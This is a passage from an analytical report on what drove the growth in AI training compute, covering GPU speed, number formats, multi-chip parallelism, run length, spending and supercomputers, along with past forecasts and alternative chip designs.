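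Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, raised 16-bit speed only to about 2,500 TFLOP/s. Nvidia again plans to rely on 4-bit arithmetic for the next generation, Rubin. According to the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Rubin has two large chips made with a 3-nanometre process and reaches 50,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits without sparsity, more than three times as fast as Blackwell Ultra. The designers made room for more arithmetic circuits by moving the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate pieces of silicon.

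### Trends across many chips

Epoch AI's data on accelerators used for machine learning show the same pattern as the individual flagships, which suggests that the flagships are not exceptional. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how long different properties take to double. The first five rows are from its 2023 study, and the last is from its November 2026 overview.

| Property | Doubling time, years | Growth per year |
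|---|---|---|
| FP32 FLOP/s | 2.3 | 35% |
| Transistors per chip | 2.9 | 27% |
| FP32 FLOP/s per watt | 3.0 | 26% |
| Memory capacity | 4 | 19% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 | 19% |
| Machine-learning performance per chip, since 2015 | 1.5 | 60% |

In the wider sample, FP32 speed grew a little faster than the number of transistors, as it did from the K20X to the H100. Bandwidth grew more slowly in the sample than in Nvidia's flagships, probably because the sample includes consumer cards without stacked memory.

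The 60% growth rate is higher than the FP32 rate because it includes the gains from matrix units and shorter formats. In the 2023 study, Epoch AI compared each chip's speed in these formats with its FP32 speed. The average gains were 5-fold for TF32, 8-fold for 16-bit numbers and 13-fold for 8-bit integers, all with matrix units. The H100's gains were 7-fold, 15-fold and 30-fold. An 8-fold gain equals about seven years of progress in FP32. The averages cover ten or fewer chips per format and exclude chips that do not run faster with shorter numbers, so they don't describe the typical GPU of the period.

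FP32 figures alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how fast training hardware improved. They can also exaggerate the gap between chips or rank them in the wrong order. AMD's MI300X has 2.4 times the H100's FP32 speed but only 1.3 times its 16-bit matrix speed. In Epoch AI's study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most FP32 operations per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar with 4-bit integers.

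The choice of format has an even larger effect on price-performance. Epoch AI's 2026 overview gives launch prices of $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100, and finds that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. The result depends on which speeds one compares:

| Speed of H100 | Speed of P100 | H100 ÷ P100, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, matrix units | FP32 | 17 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 16-bit | 9 |
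| FP32 | FP32 | 1.2 |

These ratios use the P100 version with a peak of 9.5 TFLOP/s in FP32, which reproduces Epoch AI's figure. They aren't adjusted for inflation. A buyer who needed FP32 got barely more speed per dollar in 2022 than in 2016. Almost all the improvement came from matrix units and 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that, across many chips, leading accelerators became 30% more cost-effective each year, doubling about every 2.6 years.

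### One-time gains in a row

Matrix instructions, shorter number formats and the joining of two chips each gave a one-time gain, but because Nvidia introduced them one after another, together they look like a faster rate of growth. From the K20X to the H100, the speed available for 16-bit training grew 1.75-fold a year. The additional transistors alone would have allowed growth of at most 1.28-fold a year, slower than the 1.48-fold annual growth in training compute before 2010. Chip design therefore raised the growth of compute per chip from below the old trend to above it.

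Even a gain of 1.75-fold a year is far below the growth in training compute, which has been more than fourfold a year since 2010. In his 2026 talk, Dally compared the 5,000-fold gain per GPU with a 10-million-fold rise in the compute needed for leading models between 2012 and 2024, and attributed the remaining factor of 2,000 to the use of many GPUs in parallel. The gap is wider for training, because the B200's 16-bit speed is only about 560 times the K20X's FP32 speed. Developers had to make up the remaining factor of about 18,000 by using more chips, running them longer and keeping them busier.

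## More chips, longer runs and larger budgets

Faster chips account for about a third of the growth in training compute between AlexNet and a large language model of 2024. Most of the rest came from using thousands of times as many chips. We get these shares by applying the four-factor formula to two runs with published figures for chips, time and utilisation.

### From two chips to 16,384

The later run is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta's summary of the model, which appears in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would take 78 days with all 16,384 GPUs running.

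| | AlexNet, 2012 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Multiple | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 49% |
| Peak TFLOP/s per chip | 1.58 | 989 | 626 | 35% |
| Days | 5.5 | 78 | 14 | 15% |
| Utilisation | 31% | 35% | 1.1 | 1% |
| Training compute, FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 81 million | 100% |

The shares are again on a logarithmic scale.

The table's split between chips and days is uncertain because Meta also reports speeds for 8,192 GPUs. If it used this smaller number for part of the training, the run lasted longer than 78 days. Total GPU-hours don't depend on the split. They grew by a factor of 117,000, from 264 to 30.84 million, which accounts for 64% of the growth in compute on a log scale.

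The table's utilisation of 35% is the total compute divided by what the GPUs could have done in 30.84 million hours at full speed. Meta reports a higher utilisation, 38% to 43%. The GPU-hours probably include time lost to breakdowns, which would lower the table's figure. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory.

The 626-fold gain in speed per chip comes partly from the change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In FP32, an H100 is only 42 times as fast as AlexNet's GTX 580. The remaining factor of 15 comes from matrix units and 16-bit numbers.

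xAI's Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, took about a billion times AlexNet's compute. Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours.

| | AlexNet | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 264 | 31 million | 246 million |
| Average TFLOP/s per GPU | 0.49 | 342 | 565 |
| Training compute, FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

GPU-hours account for 66% of the growth from AlexNet to Grok 4, almost the same share as for Llama. An average of 565 TFLOP/s would be 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, well above the best utilisation Meta reports. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the run, or one of the estimates may be wrong, since Epoch AI had to derive both from the company's vague public statements.

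Newer runs may be larger. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. At the B200's 16-bit speed and Llama's 35% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs would match Grok 4's total training compute in 75 days.

### Frontier models since 2018

A comparison of two models depends heavily on the choice of models. Epoch AI has also fitted separate trend lines, starting in 2018, to the chip speed, number of chips and training time of the top ten frontier models. It took the uncertainty intervals from 500 random draws.

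| | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The three growth rates multiply to 3.6, but the training compute of these models grew 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. It does not know all three factors for every model, so it estimated each growth rate from a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, their product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth measured directly.

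Utilisation may also have risen. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it grew about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7% of total growth (90% interval 0% to 12%). Epoch AI left utilisation out because the sample was small.

The shares change little with the choice of models. When Epoch AI used the top five models instead of the top ten, the share for the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start includes more of the one-time gain from matrix units.

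Longer training accounts for 33% of the growth in compute here, but only 15% in the comparison of AlexNet with Llama. AlexNet's five and a half days of training were already long compared with later runs in some fields. For example, the speech-recognition network Deep Speech 2 trained for five days on 16 GPUs in 2015. Much of the increase in training time therefore seems to have come after 2018.

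### Using many chips for one model

OpenAI divides the early years of GPU training into periods by the number of chips that large results used:

| Period | GPUs | Peak TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 | 1–2 |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 | 5–10 |

Between the midpoints of these ranges (on a logarithmic scale), the number of GPUs rose 11-fold and the speed of each GPU rose fivefold, so adding chips was already contributing more than making them faster. OpenAI gives no range for 2016 and 2017, but one of its examples from that period used 800 GPUs for 28 days.

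Before 2014, few researchers had the software and networks to train on many GPUs. The simplest way to do this is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a copy of the weights and runs the forward and backward passes on its own part of the batch. The chips then combine their gradients and apply the same update to every copy.

Data parallelism works well only up to a certain batch size. To keep ten times as many chips equally busy, a developer needs a batch ten times as large. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, but the random error falls only with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Beyond some point, the extra examples barely improve each update, and the network needs almost as many updates as before. OpenAI writes that these diminishing returns limited the value of larger training runs between 2014 and 2016.

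Researchers then found kinds of training that are easier to divide among many chips. The example with 800 GPUs is an architecture search, in which a program trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. By OpenAI's figures, each network took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of AlexNet's total. The networks trained separately, so the GPUs exchanged little data. Similarly, a program such as AlphaGo Zero can play many games against itself at once. OpenAI also credits methods for training with very large batches, Google's TPUs and faster links between chips.

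A large language model is harder to divide because its weights don't fit on one chip. At 16 bits each, Llama's 405 billion weights take up 810 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Meta therefore combined two methods to spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices within each layer. Meta divided every matrix among eight GPUs, each of which calculated part of the product. The GPUs had to exchange results in every layer. Meta's paper cites AlexNet, whose filters were split between two GPUs, as an early example.

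Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. Meta used 16 groups of GPUs, each with its own layers, and passed the data from group to group. To avoid having only one group at work at a time, the program cuts the batch into pieces, so that the second group can process the first piece while the first group starts on the next. Some waiting remains at the beginning and end of each batch:

idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) / (v × m)

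Here p is the number of groups, m is the number of pieces, and v is the number of separate blocks of layers that each group holds. With 16 groups, 32 pieces and one block per group, the idle time is 47% of the working time. Giving each group four smaller blocks reduces this to 12%.

Meta then used data parallelism across many copies of the model. Each batch contained about 16 million tokens, or 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Even if the whole model had fitted on one GPU, data parallelism alone could have used at most 2,048 GPUs, with one sequence on each. Splitting the model across GPUs let Meta use eight times as many.

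When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, it ran twice as many copies of the model. The batch size stayed the same, so each copy received half as many sequences and had fewer pieces to fill its pipeline. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, and the speed per GPU fell from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s, so training became 1.86 times as fast rather than twice as fast.

### Fast links between chips

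The two methods of splitting a model work only if chips can exchange data quickly. Each of Meta's servers held eight GPUs connected directly by NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest exchange, so Meta kept it within a server. The network between servers carried 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each GPU, a 67th of the bandwidth between an H100 and its own memory.

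Meta used the longest network routes for data parallelism, because a GPU can send gradients and fetch weights while it does other computation. The building had room for about 24,000 GPUs in eight groups of 3,072. GPUs within a group could communicate at full speed, but the connections between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that.

AlexNet's cards could exchange data with the rest of the computer at no more than 8 GB/s. Llama's GPUs could exchange data about six times as fast even between servers, but their peak arithmetic speed was 626 times as high. Training on thousands of chips required both faster links and software that sent as little data over them as possible.

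### Longer runs

Developers can lengthen a run without buying more chips, but this becomes less worthwhile as the run gets longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and the developer chooses to start training L years before it. Starting earlier gives more time but uses older technology. If the value of each day of training grows at a continuous rate g for later starting dates, the result of the whole run is proportional to

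L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that compute per dollar grows 1.35 times a year. Together these give g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4 per year, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Llama's 78-day training run could therefore become only about 3.3 times as long before reaching this limit. Epoch AI gives a wide interval for the best length, 6 to 14 months, and its calculation assumes steady progress in both chips and methods. But if there is any such limit, longer runs can add to the growth of compute only in the years before developers reach it.

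### Spending

Using more chips for longer costs more money, so the growth in training costs provides a check on the breakdown above. In its November 2026 overview, Epoch AI puts growth at fivefold a year for the training compute of frontier language models and 3.5-fold for training costs. Compute per dollar must then have grown by

5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43× a year

This agrees well with Epoch AI's separate estimates for chips, which range from 1.35-fold a year over the long run to 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

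In the breakdown since 2018, more chips and longer training runs together accounted for 73% of the growth in training compute. The share due to higher spending is probably somewhat larger, because developers also paid more for each chip, so part of the gain in chip speed came from spending.

Other estimates of cost growth are lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 2.4-fold a year in total training costs, including research staff. Even at that rate, larger budgets would account for 61% of the growth in compute, which was 4.2-fold a year.

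In 2018, OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy. By March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, Colossus, the data centre where xAI trained Grok 4, had hardware worth about $7 billion, at least 700 times as much.

A training run uses only part of the hardware's working life, so it costs much less than buying the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, at about $2 per H100-hour. At the same price, Llama's GPU-hours would cost about $62 million. These figures leave out failed runs and experiments.

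### AI supercomputers and the total supply of chips

Individual training runs grew along with the machines available for them. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as systems on a single site with chips suited to large-scale training. From 2019 to early 2025, they found these trends among the ten fastest:

| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | 2.5× |
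| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9× |
| Power | 2.0× |

More chips and faster chips contributed equally. Higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth in performance, a figure that falls between the two estimates for training costs.

In January 2019, the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs. It cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and needed 13 megawatts of power. By March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 GPUs and needed about 300 megawatts. These figures come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so larger systems may be missing.

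Training compute grew faster than supercomputer performance because runs also became longer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the performance needed for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year, while that of the largest company-owned systems grew 3.0-fold, a difference that is not statistically significant. These systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, even if the runs used only 40% of the chips' peak speed.

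The largest sites have since grown faster. The record for computing power at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The figures are in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. The record rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and by November it had reached 1.5 million, at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

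Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have sold, mostly from financial reports and analysts' figures. Most of its uncertainty intervals span about a factor of two. By the end of 2025, total sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). The total had tripled in a year. Because chips take months to install, perhaps only 12 to 16 million were in operation.

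If 16 million H100s could have worked together on one model, they would have completed Grok 4's training, which took 246 million GPU-hours, in about 15 hours. Companies use most of the chips for other things, including serving finished models to users, recommending posts and advertisements, and running experiments. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 two years earlier. Its share at the end of 2025 was 10% to 15% of the capacity in operation.

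### How much of the growth is hardware design

Only part of the growth in chip speed comes from better design. An H100 has 27 times as many transistors as a GTX 580 and 626 times its peak speed, so matrix units, shorter number formats and other changes contribute a factor of about 23. In the comparison of AlexNet with Llama, these changes account for 17% of the growth in training compute, and the larger number of transistors accounts for another 18%.

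A broader definition of hardware design would include NVLink and the networks between servers. Meta could not have trained one model on 16,384 GPUs without these links, but it also needed software to divide the work and money to buy the chips. Crediting the links with the whole increase in the number of chips would raise hardware design's share to 66%, which is far too high. There is no natural way to divide the increase among the links, the software and the money, because all three were necessary.

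In 2018, OpenAI similarly wrote that chips with more operations per dollar had partly driven the trend, but that the main causes were researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Supercomputers with many chips already existed, but AI researchers lacked the methods and budgets to use them. Pilz and colleagues note that Tianhe-2, a Chinese system from 2013, had 48,000 accelerators, while most of the neural networks in OpenAI's analysis used between one and eight GPUs.

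### Did GPUs attract the money?

The switch to GPUs may also have caused some of the later growth indirectly. Researchers got impressive results on cheap graphics cards, which persuaded companies to invest in neural networks. The companies bought more chips, and chip makers responded by designing chips for AI. Faster chips made larger training runs affordable, and the better models that resulted attracted more money.

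The order of events fits this account. Google's first TPU appeared in 2015 and Nvidia's first matrix units in 2017, after GPU-trained networks had come to dominate the ImageNet challenge. There is also good evidence that successful models later attracted investment. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which products such as GPT-3 led to more investment, larger supercomputers and more capable models. Companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

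AI has also become Nvidia's main business. AlexNet ran on cards that Nvidia had developed for video games. In the quarter Nvidia reported in August 2026, data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue, according to *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다* (박, 2026). Nvidia can now pay for the development of new AI chips from sales of the previous ones. Some AI companies also rent spare capacity from others. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

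Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* gives another reason to expect an indirect effect. Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is neural networks, whose basic methods existed decades before researchers had suitable chips. On this view, GPUs helped determine which kind of AI attracted investment. Once companies build chips around matrix multiplication, it is harder for methods that need other kinds of arithmetic to compete. However, the argument explains the choice of method better than the amount invested, because another method might also have attracted large budgets.

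The evidence is weakest for the first step, in which cheap GPUs led to larger budgets. Google had already used 16,000 CPU cores to train one network in 2012, before AlexNet's win. The largest rise in spending came a decade later, after ChatGPT, long after AI developers had started using chips designed for their work. By then, better training methods, more data and hundreds of millions of users also gave companies reasons to invest.

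OpenAI's statement about parallelism and spending doesn't explain why developers became willing to spend more, so GPUs may also have had an indirect effect on spending. Results obtained with GPUs probably led to some of the investment sooner, and GPUs probably let university laboratories take part in the work that attracted it. We don't know how much companies would have spent without those results, so the indirect effect cannot be given a percentage like the 23% for the switch itself.

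## Forecasts built on the trend, and whether a new chip design could repeat the jump

After OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, several forecasters extended the trend, mostly to argue that it had to end because no budget could keep up. That trend did end, but compute for the largest models has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### What a 3.4-month doubling implied

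OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. But the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

OpenAI's trend amounts to 11.5-fold growth a year. Extending it from AlphaGo Zero, at 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, to December 2022, 62 months later, gives

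1.4 × 10²³ × 2^(62/3.4) ≈ 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, used a lower trend line. It reaches just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the end of 2021. (A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day.) The table extends both lines and compares them with Epoch AI's estimates for two of the largest models.

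| | Lohn and Musser's line, FLOP | Line from AlphaGo Zero, FLOP | Actual model, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

GPT-4 used one-fiftieth of the compute that the lower line gives for three months earlier. By the time of Grok 4, the gap had grown to a factor of about 1,000.

### Early signs of a slowdown

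Growth had slowed before 2022. Epoch AI's 2022 survey cites Lyzhov (2021), who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown 550-fold in the 31 months between them.

This comparison depends on the disputed estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists a much lower figure, which probably leaves out the self-play games. By that figure, GPT-3 took about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is close to the trend. Without relying on AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 can be compared with Google's translation system of September 2016. GPT-3 came 44 months later and took about 47 times as much compute, a doubling time of about eight months. Lyzhov was therefore probably right that growth had slowed, but the near-standstill between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 did not last.

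### What the trend would have cost

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, questioned how long such fast growth could last only two months after OpenAI published its estimate. Lohn and Musser later worked out the cost in detail. At Google's rental prices, a petaFLOP/s-day cost about $450 on a TPU running at full speed. If that price stayed the same, the largest training run would cost as much as these projects by the following dates:

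| Comparison | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Entire US economy for a year | – | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would hardly have helped. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027, because each halving of the price pays for one more doubling of compute, which takes 3.4 months on the trend. The supply of chips was also a limit. By December 2025, a single training run on the trend would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

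Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. Grok 4's training cost an estimated $490 million in 2025, far less than even the first project in the table.

Lohn and Musser were less successful at predicting what would come next. They expected progress to depend much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and cited experts who doubted that developers could spread the training of models like GPT-3 over many more chips. Their example of a very large system had 4,480 GPUs. Two and a half years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384. Their cost argument ruled out 11.5-fold annual growth for more than a few years, but allowed fivefold annual growth for much longer.

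One of their estimates was fairly accurate. They calculated that training a model with 100 times as many weights as GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would take at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the real GPT-4 took about half as much.

### Projecting prices and spending separately

Many later forecasters split the trend into two factors:

training compute = spending × compute per dollar

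Compute per dollar depends on engineering and has improved fairly steadily for decades. Spending can rise much faster, but only until developers reach the most they can or will pay. A forecaster who extends a single trend line for training compute assumes, often without noticing, that budgets will keep growing at the same rate throughout the forecast period.

Suppose a training run costs $490 million today, and costs grow 3.5-fold a year while compute per dollar grows 1.43-fold. Compute then grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Suppose also that nobody will spend more than $300 billion on one run, about 1% of the US economy. Spending reaches that limit after 5.1 years. If spending then grows only with the economy, at 3% a year, compute growth slows to 1.47-fold a year.

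| | Growth in compute over ten years |
|---|---|
| One line at fivefold a year | 10 million× |
| Spending and price separately | 24,000× |

The single line is too high by a factor of about 400. The $300 billion limit is only an illustration, and a different limit would change the size of the error.

An interactive forecasting model from Epoch AI uses this method. Users set the growth of investment and of hardware price-performance separately, and the model combines them into the total FLOP available each year. Epoch AI says the model is most similar to a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra argued that the price of compute would level off at about a millionth of its 2020 level, so a forecast can limit hardware progress separately from investment.

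Epoch AI also expects that once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, compute will take substantially longer to double than the 20 months typical before 2010. Its data on GPU prices from 2006 to 2021 support this. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs commonly used in machine learning and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs. At those rates, with economic growth of 3% a year, training compute would double every 23 to 31 months.

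Faster growth would then require better hardware. The think tank CNAS, whose projection allows for limits on both cost and hardware, notes that fundamentally new computing paradigms could lead to even greater growth.

### How much room is left in formats and instructions

The move from CPUs to GPUs made hardware 4 to 16 times faster, and matrix units with 16-bit numbers later brought a further gain of about 15-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, another 15-fold gain would equal about 20 months of growth.

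Shorter number formats are unlikely to repeat the jump. In November 2026, Epoch AI judged that most of the easy gains from lower precision had been captured by 2025, since common formats had shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. If halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, going from 32 bits to 4 makes it eight times as fast. Going from 4 bits to 1 could at most quadruple the speed again, even if networks could learn with numbers that take only two values. Developers who still train with 16-bit numbers could make their training up to four times as fast by moving to 4 bits.

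Such judgements can be premature. Lohn and Musser wrote in January 2022 that lower precision was quickly reaching its practical limits, and Nvidia has since released GPUs that speed up training with 8-bit numbers. But far fewer bits are now left to remove.

Simpler instructions could also save little more energy. By Dally's figures, the overhead of a matrix instruction adds only 27% to the energy of its arithmetic, so a chip with no overhead would do only 1.27 times as much of this arithmetic for the same energy.

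### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, measured how much specialised chips had gained from design rather than from better transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its transistor size, area, clock speed and power limit. They then calculated

specialisation return = gain in performance / gain expected from physical properties

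A return of 1 means that better transistors, larger chips and more power explain the whole gain. The table shows three of the four case studies. FPGAs are chips whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture.

| Task | Chips | Gain in performance | Specialisation return | Projected further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-game graphics | GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5× |
| AlexNet and VGG | FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6 | 2.1–3.4× |
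| Bitcoin mining | Custom chips | about 600× | about 2 | 2–20× |

Bitcoin mining is the closest parallel to the move from CPUs to GPUs. Miners switched from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs, and finally to chips built only for mining. Most of the gain from design came from these switches. After that, custom chips improved mainly through better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the gain from a new type of chip a "non-recurring boost".

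In "The Accelerator Wall" (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff plotted the performance of the best chips against their physical capability and extended the trend to 5-nanometre chips, which they expected to be the last generation with smaller transistors. They called the resulting limit the accelerator wall.

Nvidia's later GPUs improved far more at neural-network arithmetic than the projection for graphics. From the P100 to the H100, 16-bit speed rose 47-fold while the number of transistors rose 5.2-fold, so speed per transistor rose about ninefold. This is consistent with Fuchs and Wentzlaff's prediction that returns in a young field such as neural networks would rise at first and then level off. From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit speed per transistor fell slightly, which also fits their prediction, but one generation is weak evidence for a lasting limit.

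### A limit on transistors

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast when GPUs will stop getting faster. They used data on 1,948 GPUs and found that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all past progress. They assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. In their median forecast, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops rising around 2033.

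In one forecast, GPU speed levels off between 2027 and 2035 at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP32, or 1.5 to 15 times the speed of an H100. The forecast leaves out matrix units, which now do most of the arithmetic in training, so it is a poor guide to the maximum speed for neural networks.

The forecast also uses the name of a manufacturing process, such as "5 nanometres", as a measure of transistor size. The numbers in these names have fallen faster than the circuits have shrunk, so transistors made with a future "0.7-nanometre" process may still be well above the physical size limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found no plateau in the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs up to 2025, but their figures include the speed of matrix units and so are not a direct test of the forecast.

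### The case for better design

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that software, algorithms and chip design can keep computers improving after transistors stop shrinking. They expect substantial but irregular gains, with diminishing returns.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes a stronger claim for chip design. It describes Galileo, a specialised chip that would outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100 even though its 12-nanometre transistors are much larger than theirs. These results come from a model of the chip, not from measurements of a real one.

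The article also estimates how much an existing design would gain from moving from 12- to 3-nanometre transistors. For a language model, it assumes that 64% of the running time is limited by arithmetic, 26% by memory bandwidth and 10% by other delays. Smaller transistors speed up the arithmetic 14.5-fold but leave bandwidth unchanged. If the other delays shrink 2.6-fold, Amdahl's law gives

1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

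Most of the remaining time goes to waiting for memory. If memory bandwidth doubled as well, the gain would be 4.7-fold. The estimate is good evidence that memory limits the benefit of faster arithmetic, but it understates the possible gain from a new generation of chips whose memory also improves.

Better software can bring large gains on existing chips. In a 2026 test reported in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, engineers combined all the steps of generating a token into one continuously running GPU program. A server with B200 GPUs then generated up to 500 tokens per second for each user, about three times as fast as before. This makes a finished model respond faster, but training might not speed up as much.

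### Tests of chips that depart from the GPU

Several companies sell chips with designs very different from those of GPUs. Groq's chip keeps all its data in fast on-chip memory. Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. These designs address the slow growth of GPU memory, whose size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

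*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five such alternatives, including Google's TPU, with GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It tested the chips with language models and small programs, and compared the makers' specifications. The table shows peak speed per unit area and the power needed for equal peak speed, both based on the specifications.

| Chip | FLOP/s per area, H100 = 1 | Power at equal FLOP/s, H100 = 1 |
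|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | about 1 | 0.54 |
| AMD MI300X | about 1 | 0.81 |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 0.40 | – |
| Groq | 0.11 | – |

A CS-3 has roughly 100 times the peak speed of a GPU, mainly because it is much larger. On paper, it performs 1.9 times as many operations per watt as the H100, but Nvidia's B200 has since reached about 1.6 times the H100's figure.

The largest measured gains were in response time. Groq's chip ran some individual operations up to 300 times as fast as an H100, mainly at small scale. But its on-chip memory holds little data, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Golden and colleagues estimated that a language model with 70 billion weights would need between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the type. Once they included communication time, Groq was no longer among the best options for generating text with that model.

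No chip was best for every task, and the alternatives to GPUs were often harder to use. Preparing a program to run on them took up to 5,000 times as long as on a GPU. Cerebras, SambaNova and Intel's Gaudi chips also used 10% to 60% more power than GPUs when idle.

Golden and colleagues tested only inference, where memory speed is often the limit. Training uses large batches and depends more on arithmetic speed, so a design that replaces arithmetic circuits with on-chip memory helps less. None of the chips in the table does much more arithmetic per area than an H100, and their advantages in power are far smaller than the 15-fold gain from matrix units and 16-bit numbers.

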